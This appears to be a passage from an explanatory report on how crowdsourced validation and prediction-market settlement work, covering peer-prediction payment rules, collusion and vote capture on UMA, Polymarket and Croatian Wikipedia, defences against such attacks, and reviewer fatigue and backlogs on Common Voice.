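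Prediction markets handle distant questions badly, even when the answer is certain to arrive. If savings earn 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. A contract that pays a dollar in ten years if an event happens would then trade at around 68 cents even if everyone considered the event inevitable, because anyone who paid more would earn less than they would from savings.

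Cost is easier to deal with, because a project can settle a random sample. Suppose traders bet on 1,000 labels, an expert checks 20 of them, and the project refunds the bets on the rest. Traders don't know which labels the expert will check, so they have a reason to be careful with all of them. But each bet has only a one in fifty chance of counting. In the earlier example, the expected profit from moving the price to 0.8 falls from 19.3 to about 0.39. Raising b from 100 to 5,000 restores the profit without increasing the expected subsidy, but the trader then has to put up 4,581 instead of 91.6, which few volunteers could afford.

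Sampling doesn't help when even the expert has no answer to look up. No later event will show which of two translations reads better, or which of two chatbot replies a person ought to prefer. An exchange could open a market on such a question and settle it by vote, but its traders would be predicting how the voters will vote.

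## Paying for honest reports without an answer key

UMA pays its voters for siding with the majority. The simplest rule of this kind is output agreement, which rewards two people if they give the same answer to the same question. But if everyone labels every image "animal", everyone gets paid without having to look at the images.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment rules. It traces output agreement to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored when their labels matched. The game banned some words and paired players at random to prevent collusion. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx still does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably can't tell one lynx from another. Later rules are designed to make honesty pay better than guessing the popular answer.

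### Scoring the prediction behind a report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the rule that gave peer prediction its name. In its example, half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%. If a buyer has a bad experience, the product is probably poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. A buyer rewarded for matching the next report therefore has a better chance of earning the reward by lying and saying "good".

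Peer prediction instead uses each buyer's report to calculate how likely the next buyer is to report "good" or "bad". The first buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability calculated for the next buyer's actual report.

| Buyer reports | Calculated chance that the next report is "good" | Score if it is "good" | Score if it is "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
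| "Bad" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

The dissatisfied buyer expects a score of −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one, so the honest report is the better choice. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply the scores so that the payments compensate for effort. The organiser does the arithmetic, so the buyer only has to report the experience.

The arithmetic depends on everyone sharing the organiser's starting beliefs. Suppose the dissatisfied buyer thinks 90% of products are good, while the organiser uses 50%. The buyer then sees a 73% chance that the next person will report "good", and expects −0.66 from reporting honestly but −0.58 from lying.

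The lazy answer also still scores better than honest reporting. If all buyers always report "good", each scores −0.34 every time, while honest buyers average −0.63.

### Asking people to predict the answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, also from 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know anyone's starting beliefs. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The answer then earns

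ln(actual share of people who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares),

and the prediction earns a separate score for accuracy. An answer therefore pays well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

This favours honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. In the example above, dissatisfied buyers predict that 46% of reports will be "bad", while satisfied buyers predict 29%. Suppose the product is poor and the crowd is large, so that 55% report "bad". The geometric mean of the predictions is 37.5%, so "bad" earns ln(0.55/0.375) = 0.38, while "good" earns −0.30. A dissatisfied buyer doesn't know whether the product is good or poor, but averaged over both possibilities, they expect 0.15 from honesty and −0.19 from lying.

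The original version needs many respondents because it compares predictions with actual shares. Lehmann points out that nobody can check a prediction of one in sixteen with fewer than sixteen answers. Later versions work with two or three people. The rule still assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs, which the organiser needn't know, but Lehmann cites public datasets in which those beliefs differ widely.

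### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Validators usually judge many items, which provides another way to detect lazy agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay two raters for agreeing on the same item but subtract how often their answers would match on different items:

payment = A − [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

Here A is 1 if the raters agree on the shared item and 0 if they don't, and a and b are the shares of "yes" answers each gives on other items. The two raters' sets of other items must not overlap.

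Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half the items, and two honest raters are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their answers to two different items match half the time. Each rater therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per item on average.

| What the two raters do | Match on the same item | Match across items | Average payment |
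|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One judges honestly, one always says "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge carefully, then reverse every answer | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

The subtraction corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, and it likewise gives low scores when most items have the same true answer. If the raters' accuracy is p and the share of true "yes" items is h, the average payment is 2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h). (The last line of Dasgupta and Ghosh's derivation omits the factor of 2.) When 90% of the items deserve a "yes", the honest raters earn an average of only 0.065 points per item. If a rater values the effort of judging an item carefully at 5 cents, the organiser must pay more than 77 cents per point in this case, compared with 28 cents when the true answers are evenly split.

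Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no stable pattern of behaviour pays raters more than everyone making an effort and reporting honestly. Everyone reversing their answers pays equally well, but even a small chance that each item has a trusted, honest rater essentially rules out that behaviour. The proof assumes that each item is a yes-or-no question with a true answer, that raters are right at least half the time, and that they don't know how they are paired.

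Later rules extend the idea to more than two answers. Correlated Agreement rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often on the same item than on different items, so two raters could earn something for "leopard" and "cheetah" if people often confuse those animals. Lehmann also describes a family of rules with stronger guarantees, which needs at least two questions per possible answer, or 20 for a ten-point scale. The simpler Square Root Agreement Rule divides the reward for a match by the square root of the answer's popularity, so a match on "Iberian lynx" pays more than one on "lynx". However, it pays nothing to two forecasters who say 8% and 9%. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have adapted peer prediction for evaluating and training language models.

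### What a truthful equilibrium leaves open

These rules usually guarantee a truthful equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, nobody can expect to gain by lying. The guarantee doesn't cover what people should do if they expect others to lie. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that in the original kind of peer prediction, the honest equilibrium typically isn't the one that pays the most.

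The multi-task rule fixes this only if the raters' information is about the right question. Suppose raters are asked whether essays are well argued, but they answer "yes" to every long essay and "no" to every short one. They always agree on the same essay, and if half the essays are long, their answers on different essays match half the time. They therefore earn 0.50 per item, nearly three times as much as honest raters, with very little reading. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that raters see only a noisy version of the true answer.

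A few expert checks wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, everyone else judges by length, and an infallible expert sometimes replaces the partner. Someone who switched to honest judgment would earn 0.30 when paired with the expert and nothing otherwise. If every comparison paid at the same rate, honest judgment would earn more than judging by length only if the expert took part in more than 62.5% of comparisons. The organiser could pay more for comparisons with the expert, but then the incentive would come mainly from the expert's answers.

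Raters may coordinate this way without conspiring, by independently settling on the easiest feature to see. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes included such coordination in simulations based on three million peer assessments from edX, an online-course platform.

Chance also affects the payments. If the comparisons were independent, an honest rater in the 0.18 example would earn nothing or lose points over ten items about 27% of the time. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) therefore proposes judging rules by whether the payments turn out to be fair as well as by whether they encourage honesty.

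People may not value every extra point equally. A student who needs 80 points for an A may prefer a risky false report to an honest one with a higher average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) proposes a stricter standard: for any score threshold, an honest report must have at least as good a chance of reaching it as a false one.

### Experiments with people

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction on online workers. In each round, a group of players visited an imaginary house that gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time, and gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly received one sweet, claimed to have one kind or the other, and was rewarded according to everyone's claims. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. They played 20 or 30 rounds and received a $1 fee plus their average reward as a bonus.

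The researchers tried four payment rules, all of which had a truthful equilibrium:

| Payment rule | Honest play pays | Identical claims pay | Games that ended in coordination | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Three players, equal pay | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Four players, identical claims unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three against one | None |
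| Four players, identical claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

Under the second rule, players chose gummy bears because they were slightly more common overall, at 55%. The last two rules prevented most of the coordination but didn't make players honest. More than half of the players under the third rule mixed their answers almost at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated.

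Other players received a flat $0.90 per round and played alone. Two-thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with 15–20% under three of the peer-prediction rules. This is good evidence that paying for agreement can teach people to game the system. It is weaker evidence that flat pay would work for ordinary validation, because listening to a clip or reading an essay takes effort and reporting a sweet does not. Playing repeatedly with the same partners also made coordination easier.

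In most experiments with the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers tell people that honest answers earn the most without explaining why, so the experiments don't really test the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. When they were told that honesty paid, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the assurance reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

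Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment without the assurance, showing participants only their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which does support the scoring rule itself.

A later experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested whether payment can motivate effort. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles the researchers had chosen. They could draw a marble from the chosen box as a clue, but first had to complete an unpaid task. People who bet on what other participants would answer did more of these tasks than people paid a flat amount, but fewer than people who bet on the correct answer. Those who made more effort were more accurate. The researchers explained the payments fully, so this is a more direct test than the studies that relied on an assurance.

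However, a very similar betting rule made no difference to honesty in another study. Lehmann calls the evidence on these rules "limited and generally weak" and concludes that organisations shouldn't adopt them yet.

### Markets that settle themselves

Peer prediction would work better if the other person's report were a good substitute for the truth. Karger and colleagues tested this idea in 2021 with 1,284 online participants. Some earned more for matching the predictions of highly skilled forecasters, and these participants were nearly as accurate as those scored against actual outcomes. But they knew the forecasters were skilled, which gave them a good reason to aim for the truth.

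Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a market to produce a better-informed reference. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and make their own. After each prediction, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last trader's prediction then stands in for the outcome, so no real event has to settle the market. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and each earlier one receives

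b[r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))],

where q₀ is the prediction before the trader arrived, q is the trader's own, r is the final one, and b sets the size of the payments. With b = 100, a trader who moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 12.3 if the final prediction is 0.75 and loses 22.3 if it is 0.5. If everyone repeats the existing prediction, nobody earns anything apart from the flat fees.

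Without the flat fees, traders could profit by misleading the person whose prediction determines their pay. Exaggerating might push the final prediction closer to certainty, which can increase a trader's reward. If enough people with independent information trade between a false report and the final prediction, the report has little effect on that prediction.

Srinivasan and colleagues derive a formula for how many later traders are enough. If everyone has a single yes-or-no clue that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives six. An organiser who wanted about 30 traders to receive scored payments would then close the market with probability 1/36 after each prediction. The market would have 36 traders on average, and the last six would receive flat fees. If the organiser doesn't know how finely the traders' information varies, the formula can't give an exact number, but requiring more later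 traders still reduces the possible gain from lying.

The proof also assumes that traders are rational, care only about their average payment and share the same starting beliefs. Each trader must have some evidence about the true answer but never enough to settle it, and that evidence must be independent of the other traders' evidence once the true answer is fixed. This last condition fails if many traders rely on the same mistaken article. The final trader may then repeat the mistake, and the market will reward everyone who moved the prediction towards it.

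Letting traders submit evidence might expose such a mistake, but *Evidence Markets* (2026) explains that peer prediction's guarantees don't fully carry over when the people who verify the evidence can also trade.

Srinivasan and colleagues left testing with people for future work. Lehmann describes one market that researchers settled at its final prices because the psychology replications it covered were taking too long. None of the participating psychologists objected, but they had traded believing that real results would determine their pay. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show what people would do in a market designed to settle without such results.

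## Collusion and capture

Most of the errors discussed so far have been honest mistakes, such as a listener mishearing a word or several volunteers misreading the same blurred photograph. But some people deliberately try to get a wrong answer accepted. They can pose as several contributors (a Sybil attack), recruit real people to vote with them, or buy votes if votes are for sale.

A Sybil attack, in which one person controls many accounts, defeats rules that give every account one vote. Coordination defeats rules that treat agreement between separate people as independent evidence, even if the platform has verified everyone's identity. Buying votes defeats rules that weight votes by money, and platforms usually don't forbid it.

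### Fake accounts, friends and bought votes

In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur named the Sybil attack, in which one person is behind many accounts. He showed that a system can almost never rule out such an attack unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Public leaderboards that rank AI models by visitors' votes have the same weakness.

Common Voice looks like an easy target because it has long let people vote without an account. Two matching votes decide a clip, so two colluding accounts can approve a bad clip or reject a good one if they can choose which clips they check and vote before two honest listeners do. On Snapshot Serengeti, the first five accounts to see a photograph could retire it by all marking it empty.

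Weighting votes by skill can help a patient attacker. Someone could label gold items carefully for weeks, earn a nearly perfect record and then use the extra weight on one target. Two such accounts could be enough to retire a galaxy under the SWAP algorithm.

When a platform weights votes by money, extra accounts add no voting power, since ten wallets with 1,000 tokens each have the same power as one wallet with 10,000. But extra accounts can still hide what someone is doing. One trader used four Polymarket accounts to bet $45 million on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election, and Fortune (2024) suggests the trader wanted to keep the price from rising too fast during the purchases.

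Voting power on UMA is concentrated in a few wallets. Rahman and colleagues found that the top five controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%, which is enough to pass any result. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* recorded one round in which 22 of 362 voters held 94.6% of the tokens committed by then. The true concentration could be higher or lower because, as *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) points out, a blockchain address doesn't necessarily identify the owner. One person may have several wallets, and one wallet may pool many people's tokens.

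Coordination between real people is the hardest to prove. DL News examined a private chat group of Polymarket traders and found that prominent members had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost. One member, Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven such markets. Kylasa denied wrongdoing and said the group only discussed trades and often disagreed. Good traders would also win more often than they lost, so the winnings alone don't show that anyone rigged a vote.

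There are few documented cases of vote-rigging on Common Voice and Zooniverse. The nearest are the synthetic Russian clips, where the problem was the uploads rather than the votes, and the few Galaxy Zoo volunteers who overused the "star or artifact" answer. Cheating is probably rare because nobody profits from mislabeling a galaxy. But rigged votes would also be hard to detect, since nobody loses money on a bad clip and complains.

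### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Traders exchanged about $7 million in contracts. Somebody proposed settling the market as "yes", although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Others disputed the proposal, so it went to UMA's token holders for a vote. Polymarket clarified that it was too early to settle, but the token holders voted "yes" and the market paid out accordingly.

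Traders blamed one large holder. An anonymous article, *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, put this holder's share at 25% of the votes, from 5 million tokens in three accounts. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) names a single wallet, BornTooLate.eth, with about 1.3 million tokens. At that ratio, 1.3 million tokens would be about 6.5% of the votes, so the 25% figure depends on the same person having controlled all three accounts.

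Even with 25% of the votes, the holder would have needed about 53% of everyone else's (0.40 / 0.75) to reach 65%. Many other people must therefore have voted "yes". It isn't clear why, but they may have expected "yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for losing. Rahman and colleagues cite the case when they explain that voters might be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong outcome. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* quotes an X user who said that Polymarket issued its clarification only after everyone had committed their votes, and who called the whole affair negligence. UMA's supporters also denied that there had been an attack.

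The amounts of money involved aren't clear evidence of an attack either. The biggest winner made about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000, while 1.3 million tokens would have cost more than $2 million. BornTooLate.eth had also started collecting them over a year earlier, so it seems unlikely that someone bought them all just to win this bet. But voting doesn't use up tokens, so someone who already owned them could have swung the result for a small profit at almost no cost.

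Polymarket admitted that the market had settled "against the expectations of our users and our clarification", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket refused to refund anyone because it didn't consider this a market failure, and promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat.

### Voters with bets of their own

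In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of who votes in these disputes. The newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*).

Barron's found conflicts far more often. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had settled over four months. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had an active bet on the market. Chance can't explain the gap between 72% and one in five, because the sample implies a true rate of roughly 58% to 83%. The two newspapers probably used different periods or different ways of matching voters to bets.

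In all 36 markets, the voters chose the outcome they had bet on. This doesn't prove that the bets caused the votes, since someone who sincerely believes the answer is "yes" will both bet and vote that way. But reading the evidence should occasionally convince honest voters that they bet on the wrong side. Some of them may have sold their contracts before voting and so dropped out of the count. Even so, it is suspicious that nobody voted against their own bet.

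Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes hadn't changed the outcome of any vote and were "meaningless to the final resolution". Lambur had earlier told Craig that there was no evidence of collusion. Polymarket replied that voters lose part of their stake for incorrect votes, whatever bets they hold, and that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote in the past 12 months. Market Briefs, however, puts the past year's disputes at close to 2,000 contracts with roughly $5 billion at stake.

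Lambur's reply covers the votes but not their influence on other people. Devor describes a market on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. A voter with roughly 10% of the voting power announced a "yes" vote in UMA's chat, and the price rose to 96.5 cents without any new news. Then Polymarket announced that credible reports had not confirmed a conversation. Dozens of voters switched sides, and "no" won. Barron's identified two voters with bets on this market, and both had bet on "no".

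Influence like this is especially powerful in disputes because disputed cases tend to be unclear. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that the parties would usually settle without a vote if the right answer were obvious, so voters often have no obvious answer to converge on. If every honest voter recognises the right answer, an attacker needs 65% of the votes to pass a false one. If the honest voters are evenly split, the attacker needs only 30%, because half of the remaining 70% will vote the same way anyway, for a total of 65%.

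The platform's own interpretation can also decide a vote. In June 2026, traders disputed a $60 million Polymarket market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, and "no" won. One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, complained in The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* that voters had to approve whatever Polymarket wrote into the rules. If that is right, the vote was not an independent check on Polymarket.

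### Sockpuppets and the capture of Croatian Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, a sockpuppet is an extra account that someone uses to deceive others. An editor who suspects one can open a public investigation and list the evidence, such as two accounts making the same unusual spelling mistakes and always joining the same arguments. A few trusted volunteers can also compare the accounts' technical records, such as IP addresses. In 2015, English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles in a single case of undisclosed paid editing, known as Orangemoody.

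Technical records don't help when the extra voters are friends using their own accounts. Wikipedia therefore lets editors treat several accounts that behave identically in a dispute as one person when they can't tell whether different people are behind them. This can be unfair to people who hold the same view independently, but it removes most of the advantage of recruiting supporters. It also depends on administrators applying the rules fairly.

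From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and gave it a far-right slant. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany, including the killings at the Jasenovac concentration camp. When other editors tried to correct the articles, the group reverted their changes and blocked them.

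Blocking editors changes who gets to vote. Suppose six of ten editors object to a false sentence and the other four, all administrators, support it. Once the administrators have blocked three objectors, the sentence has a majority of four to three. Once they have blocked all six, its support is unanimous, and measured agreement among the remaining editors is high even though the sentence is false.

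The capture of Croatian Wikipedia was public knowledge by 2013, when Croatian newspapers wrote about it and the education minister advised students not to use the site. Editors also complained to the wider Wikimedia community that year, but the language editions largely govern themselves, and the group stayed in control for years. The community banned one leading administrator from all Wikimedia projects and removed others from their posts only in 2020 and 2021. The Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's critical assessment of the site in 2021.

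Serbian Wikipedia is similar to the Croatian edition in size and age and faced similar pressure, but it largely escaped capture. Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill interviewed members of both communities to find out why. They concluded that the Croatian edition was an especially attractive target, was slow to open its administration to new people in its early years, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. The evidence is limited to interviews about two communities, but the explanation is plausible because a small circle of administrators who trust each other is easier to take over than a larger group with written procedures.

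### What an attack has to cost

Attackers who care about money will not attack if the stake they would lose exceeds what they would gain from a wrong decision. If they would gain $2 million and have $1 million at stake, the attack is profitable even if they are certain to lose the whole stake.

An attacker can make a large profit because losing contracts are cheap once the truth is known. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who buys these contracts for almost nothing and then manipulates the settlement. For example, a million contracts at 3 cents each cost $30,000 and pay $1 million if the vote settles on the wrong outcome.

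The chance of punishment matters as much as its size. Suppose attackers keep their winnings but lose their stake if a reviewer catches them. If they would win $2 million and have staked $3 million, certain detection would leave them $1 million worse off. But if the reviewer catches only half of such attacks, their expected gain is $500,000 (2 − 0.5 × 3), and the stake would have to be more than $4 million to deter them.

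The same stake also can't protect several markets at once unless someone tracks how much of it is already committed. Suppose the same $1 million of voters' stake backs two markets, and corrupting each would earn an attacker $650,000. Attackers who hold 65% of the stake can corrupt both markets and gain $1.3 million while risking only $650,000. Liu and colleagues' system divides each market's required stake among its voters and postpones markets if any voter's total share across markets exceeds what that voter has at risk.

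UMA relies on the price of its token, rather than its formal penalties, to meet the condition. As Kota explains, the designers intended that acquiring enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than the corruption could earn. The penalty for a losing vote is 0.1% of the stake, or about $2,000 for BornTooLate.eth's holdings at the time, and there is no penalty for a winning vote, even if it is false.

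In May 2026, the token traded at about 51 cents, 98% below its peak, and all the tokens in circulation were worth roughly $46 million. Betmoar's snapshot shows 19.7 million staked tokens, 65% of which is 12.81 million. At 51 cents each, buying that many from existing voters would cost $6.5 million. Someone who bought unstaked tokens and staked them would need about 36.6 million to reach 65%, because their own stake would raise the total. Those tokens would cost about $18.7 million. Large purchases would also push up the price.

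The purchase price overstates the attackers' cost, though, because they could sell the tokens afterwards and lose only as much as the price had fallen. Lambur argues that manipulation would make the token worthless, but the Ukraine vote didn't do that. Rahman and colleagues warn that each successful attack could lower the price and make the next one cheaper. A coalition of the 13 largest wallets wouldn't have to buy any tokens.

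### Testing the defences

**Random assignment** prevents colluders from choosing their target. Suppose honest validators are always right, and the site assigns each item to validators at random. The attacker then wins only if fake accounts make up most of the panel:

| Attacker's share of accounts | Wins with three validators | Wins with fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 5.0% |
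| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If items are assigned at random among 1,000 honest validators, an attacker needs 111 fake accounts to make up 10% of the pool. That is much harder than attacking a two-vote system where people pick their own items, which takes only two accounts, but a program can create 111 accounts quickly. With that 10% share, someone who uploads 1,000 bad clips would get about 28 of them past panels of three. If validators can skip items freely, colluders can keep skipping until the target appears. Random assignment suits Common Voice and Zooniverse better than Wikipedia, where people need to work on subjects they know.

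**Identity checks** make fake accounts harder to create. A check can rely on a track record instead of a passport. German Wikipedia and UMA give some rights only to people with a track record, so each new fake identity takes work. Stricter checks deter volunteers who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. No identity check stops real people from colluding, and Croatian Wikipedia's administrators didn't need fake names to block their opponents.

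**Secret votes** make it harder for voters to copy the majority. But UMA's period of secrecy doesn't prevent a large holder from announcing a choice in the chat, as happened in the Trump–Xi market. And because the votes are later made public, anyone who bribes a voter can check the vote. Permanent secrecy would prevent this, but it would also have prevented Barron's from comparing votes with bets. When a few large holders decide a vote, outsiders need to watch them, so publishing the votes afterwards is probably better.

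Gold items catch people who vote without looking, but rarely catch colluders who know their target, because colluders can answer everything else honestly. An account that gives 399 careful answers and one corrupt one will score very well on any set of gold items that doesn't include the target.

**Conflict-of-interest rules** would bar people from voting on markets in which they have bets. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as "Scout" over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting while holding positions and told the Wall Street Journal that the only alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People with money at stake do have a reason to study the evidence, but they could post what they find and leave the voting to others. The bigger problem is enforcement, because a trader can bet from another wallet or ask a friend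 to do it. Liu and colleagues therefore let voters bet and try to make cheating unprofitable.

**Appeal to an independent reviewer** can work against fake accounts, coordinated friends and bought votes, because the reviewer judges the evidence instead of counting votes. The reviewer must be outside the group and have the power to overrule it. Croatian Wikipedia had no effective appeal for years, because complaints went to the people who had caused them or to a wider community that was reluctant to intervene. Appeals could also go to a random panel. Rahman and colleagues suggest drawing a larger panel at each appeal and charging more for it, so that capture becomes more expensive only when a dispute continues.

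These defences don't protect the evidence. In November 2025, someone edited a widely used map of the war in Ukraine to show a false Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad, just as a Polymarket bet was due to settle. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the market relied on this map. An honest voter or reviewer who checked the map while it showed the false advance would have confirmed the wrong answer. Waiting a day before paying out, and requiring a second source that doesn't copy the first, would make this kind of fraud harder.

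## Fatigue and too few checkers

Peer validation can also go wrong when nobody cheats, because validators get tired and make more mistakes, or because there are too few of them and contributions are left waiting. If Common Voice listeners' error rate rose from 20% to 30%, the two-vote rule would get 21.6% of clips wrong instead of 10.4%. The average clip would need only 4% more votes, so the queue would hardly change.

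### Attention over a session

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch or listen for occasional brief signals. They detected fewer of the signals after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to concentrate had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced it. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

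These results may not carry over fully to peer validation. Mackworth's participants could not recover a signal they missed, whereas a Common Voice listener can replay a clip and stop at any time. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Kenji Hata and colleagues analysed millions of annotations by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, and found that each worker's quality stayed very stable over weeks or months. But a stable average over months could still hide a drop in quality at the end of each session.

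Most volunteers probably stop before they get tired. Of the 13,988 people who classified drone photographs in *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images*, 86% made fewer than 50 classifications. But the ten most active people made 18% of the total, or about 24,000 each, so fatigue among a few people could affect a large share of the data.

### Missing what is rare

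People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Validators often look for rare things, because most clips are fine and most photographs of the sky contain no gravitational lens.

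*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Telling people after every image whether they were right made them even more reluctant, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, so the average may be too high.

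Inattention could explain much of this apparent reluctance. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) paid participants recruited through Prolific to look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when Ts were rare. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Caruso and colleagues, because people who stop paying attention report fewer targets and also raise fewer false alarms. Klein and Feltmate note that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a mixture of greater caution and poorer perception.

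Dewis and colleagues' participants are the closest to paid annotators, but they were searching for letters, not judging speech or text. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates can reach 40% or more when at most one display in ten has a target. If the effect carries over to Common Voice and each listener misses 40% of bad clips instead of 20%, a bad clip would pass with probability 35% instead of 10%. In the earlier example, where 12% of uploads were bad, the share of bad clips in the accepted pile would rise from 1.6% to about 5%.

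Low effort can look much like fatigue. In *Exploring applications of crowdsourcing to cryo-EM*, researchers asked paid MTurk workers and Zooniverse volunteers to mark particles in microscope images. Individual volunteers missed more particles, partly because many submitted images with nothing marked. Combining the marks of five volunteers made the results as good as the paid data. The researchers kept every particle that at least one person had marked, which corrects for misses but also keeps everyone's false alarms.

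### The Pashto backlog

Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan with more than 60 million speakers, shows what happens when recording outruns checking. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, followed its Common Voice collection from 2023 to 2025, and Mozilla Common Voice's datasheet adds the release of March 2026:

| Release | Hours recorded | Hours validated | Validated share | Other hours |
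|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1.49 | 1.27 | 85% | 0.22 |
| December 2024 | 115.13 | 64.36 | 56% | 50.77 |
| December 2025 | 2,768.7 | 975.89 | 35.2% | 1,792.81 |
| March 2026 | 5,313.64 | 3,041.86 | 57.2% | 2,271.78 |

Most of the growth in 2025 came at the end of the year. Hanif Rahman (2026), in *Pashto Common Voice*, counts 107,781 clips in the September release, of which 60,337 were validated. By December there were 2,407,799 clips. Volunteers had therefore added about 25,000 clips a day for three months, while the number of validated clips grew by about 7,000 a day. That left 1,571,559 clips waiting for a verdict. (The three groups of clips in the December release add up to about 107,800 fewer than the stated total, so the counts are approximate.)

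Over the next three months, listeners validated another 2.1 million clips, and the validated share rose to 57.2%. But people kept recording, and the number of clips waiting grew to 1,896,582. A project's backlog can therefore grow even while its validated share rises.

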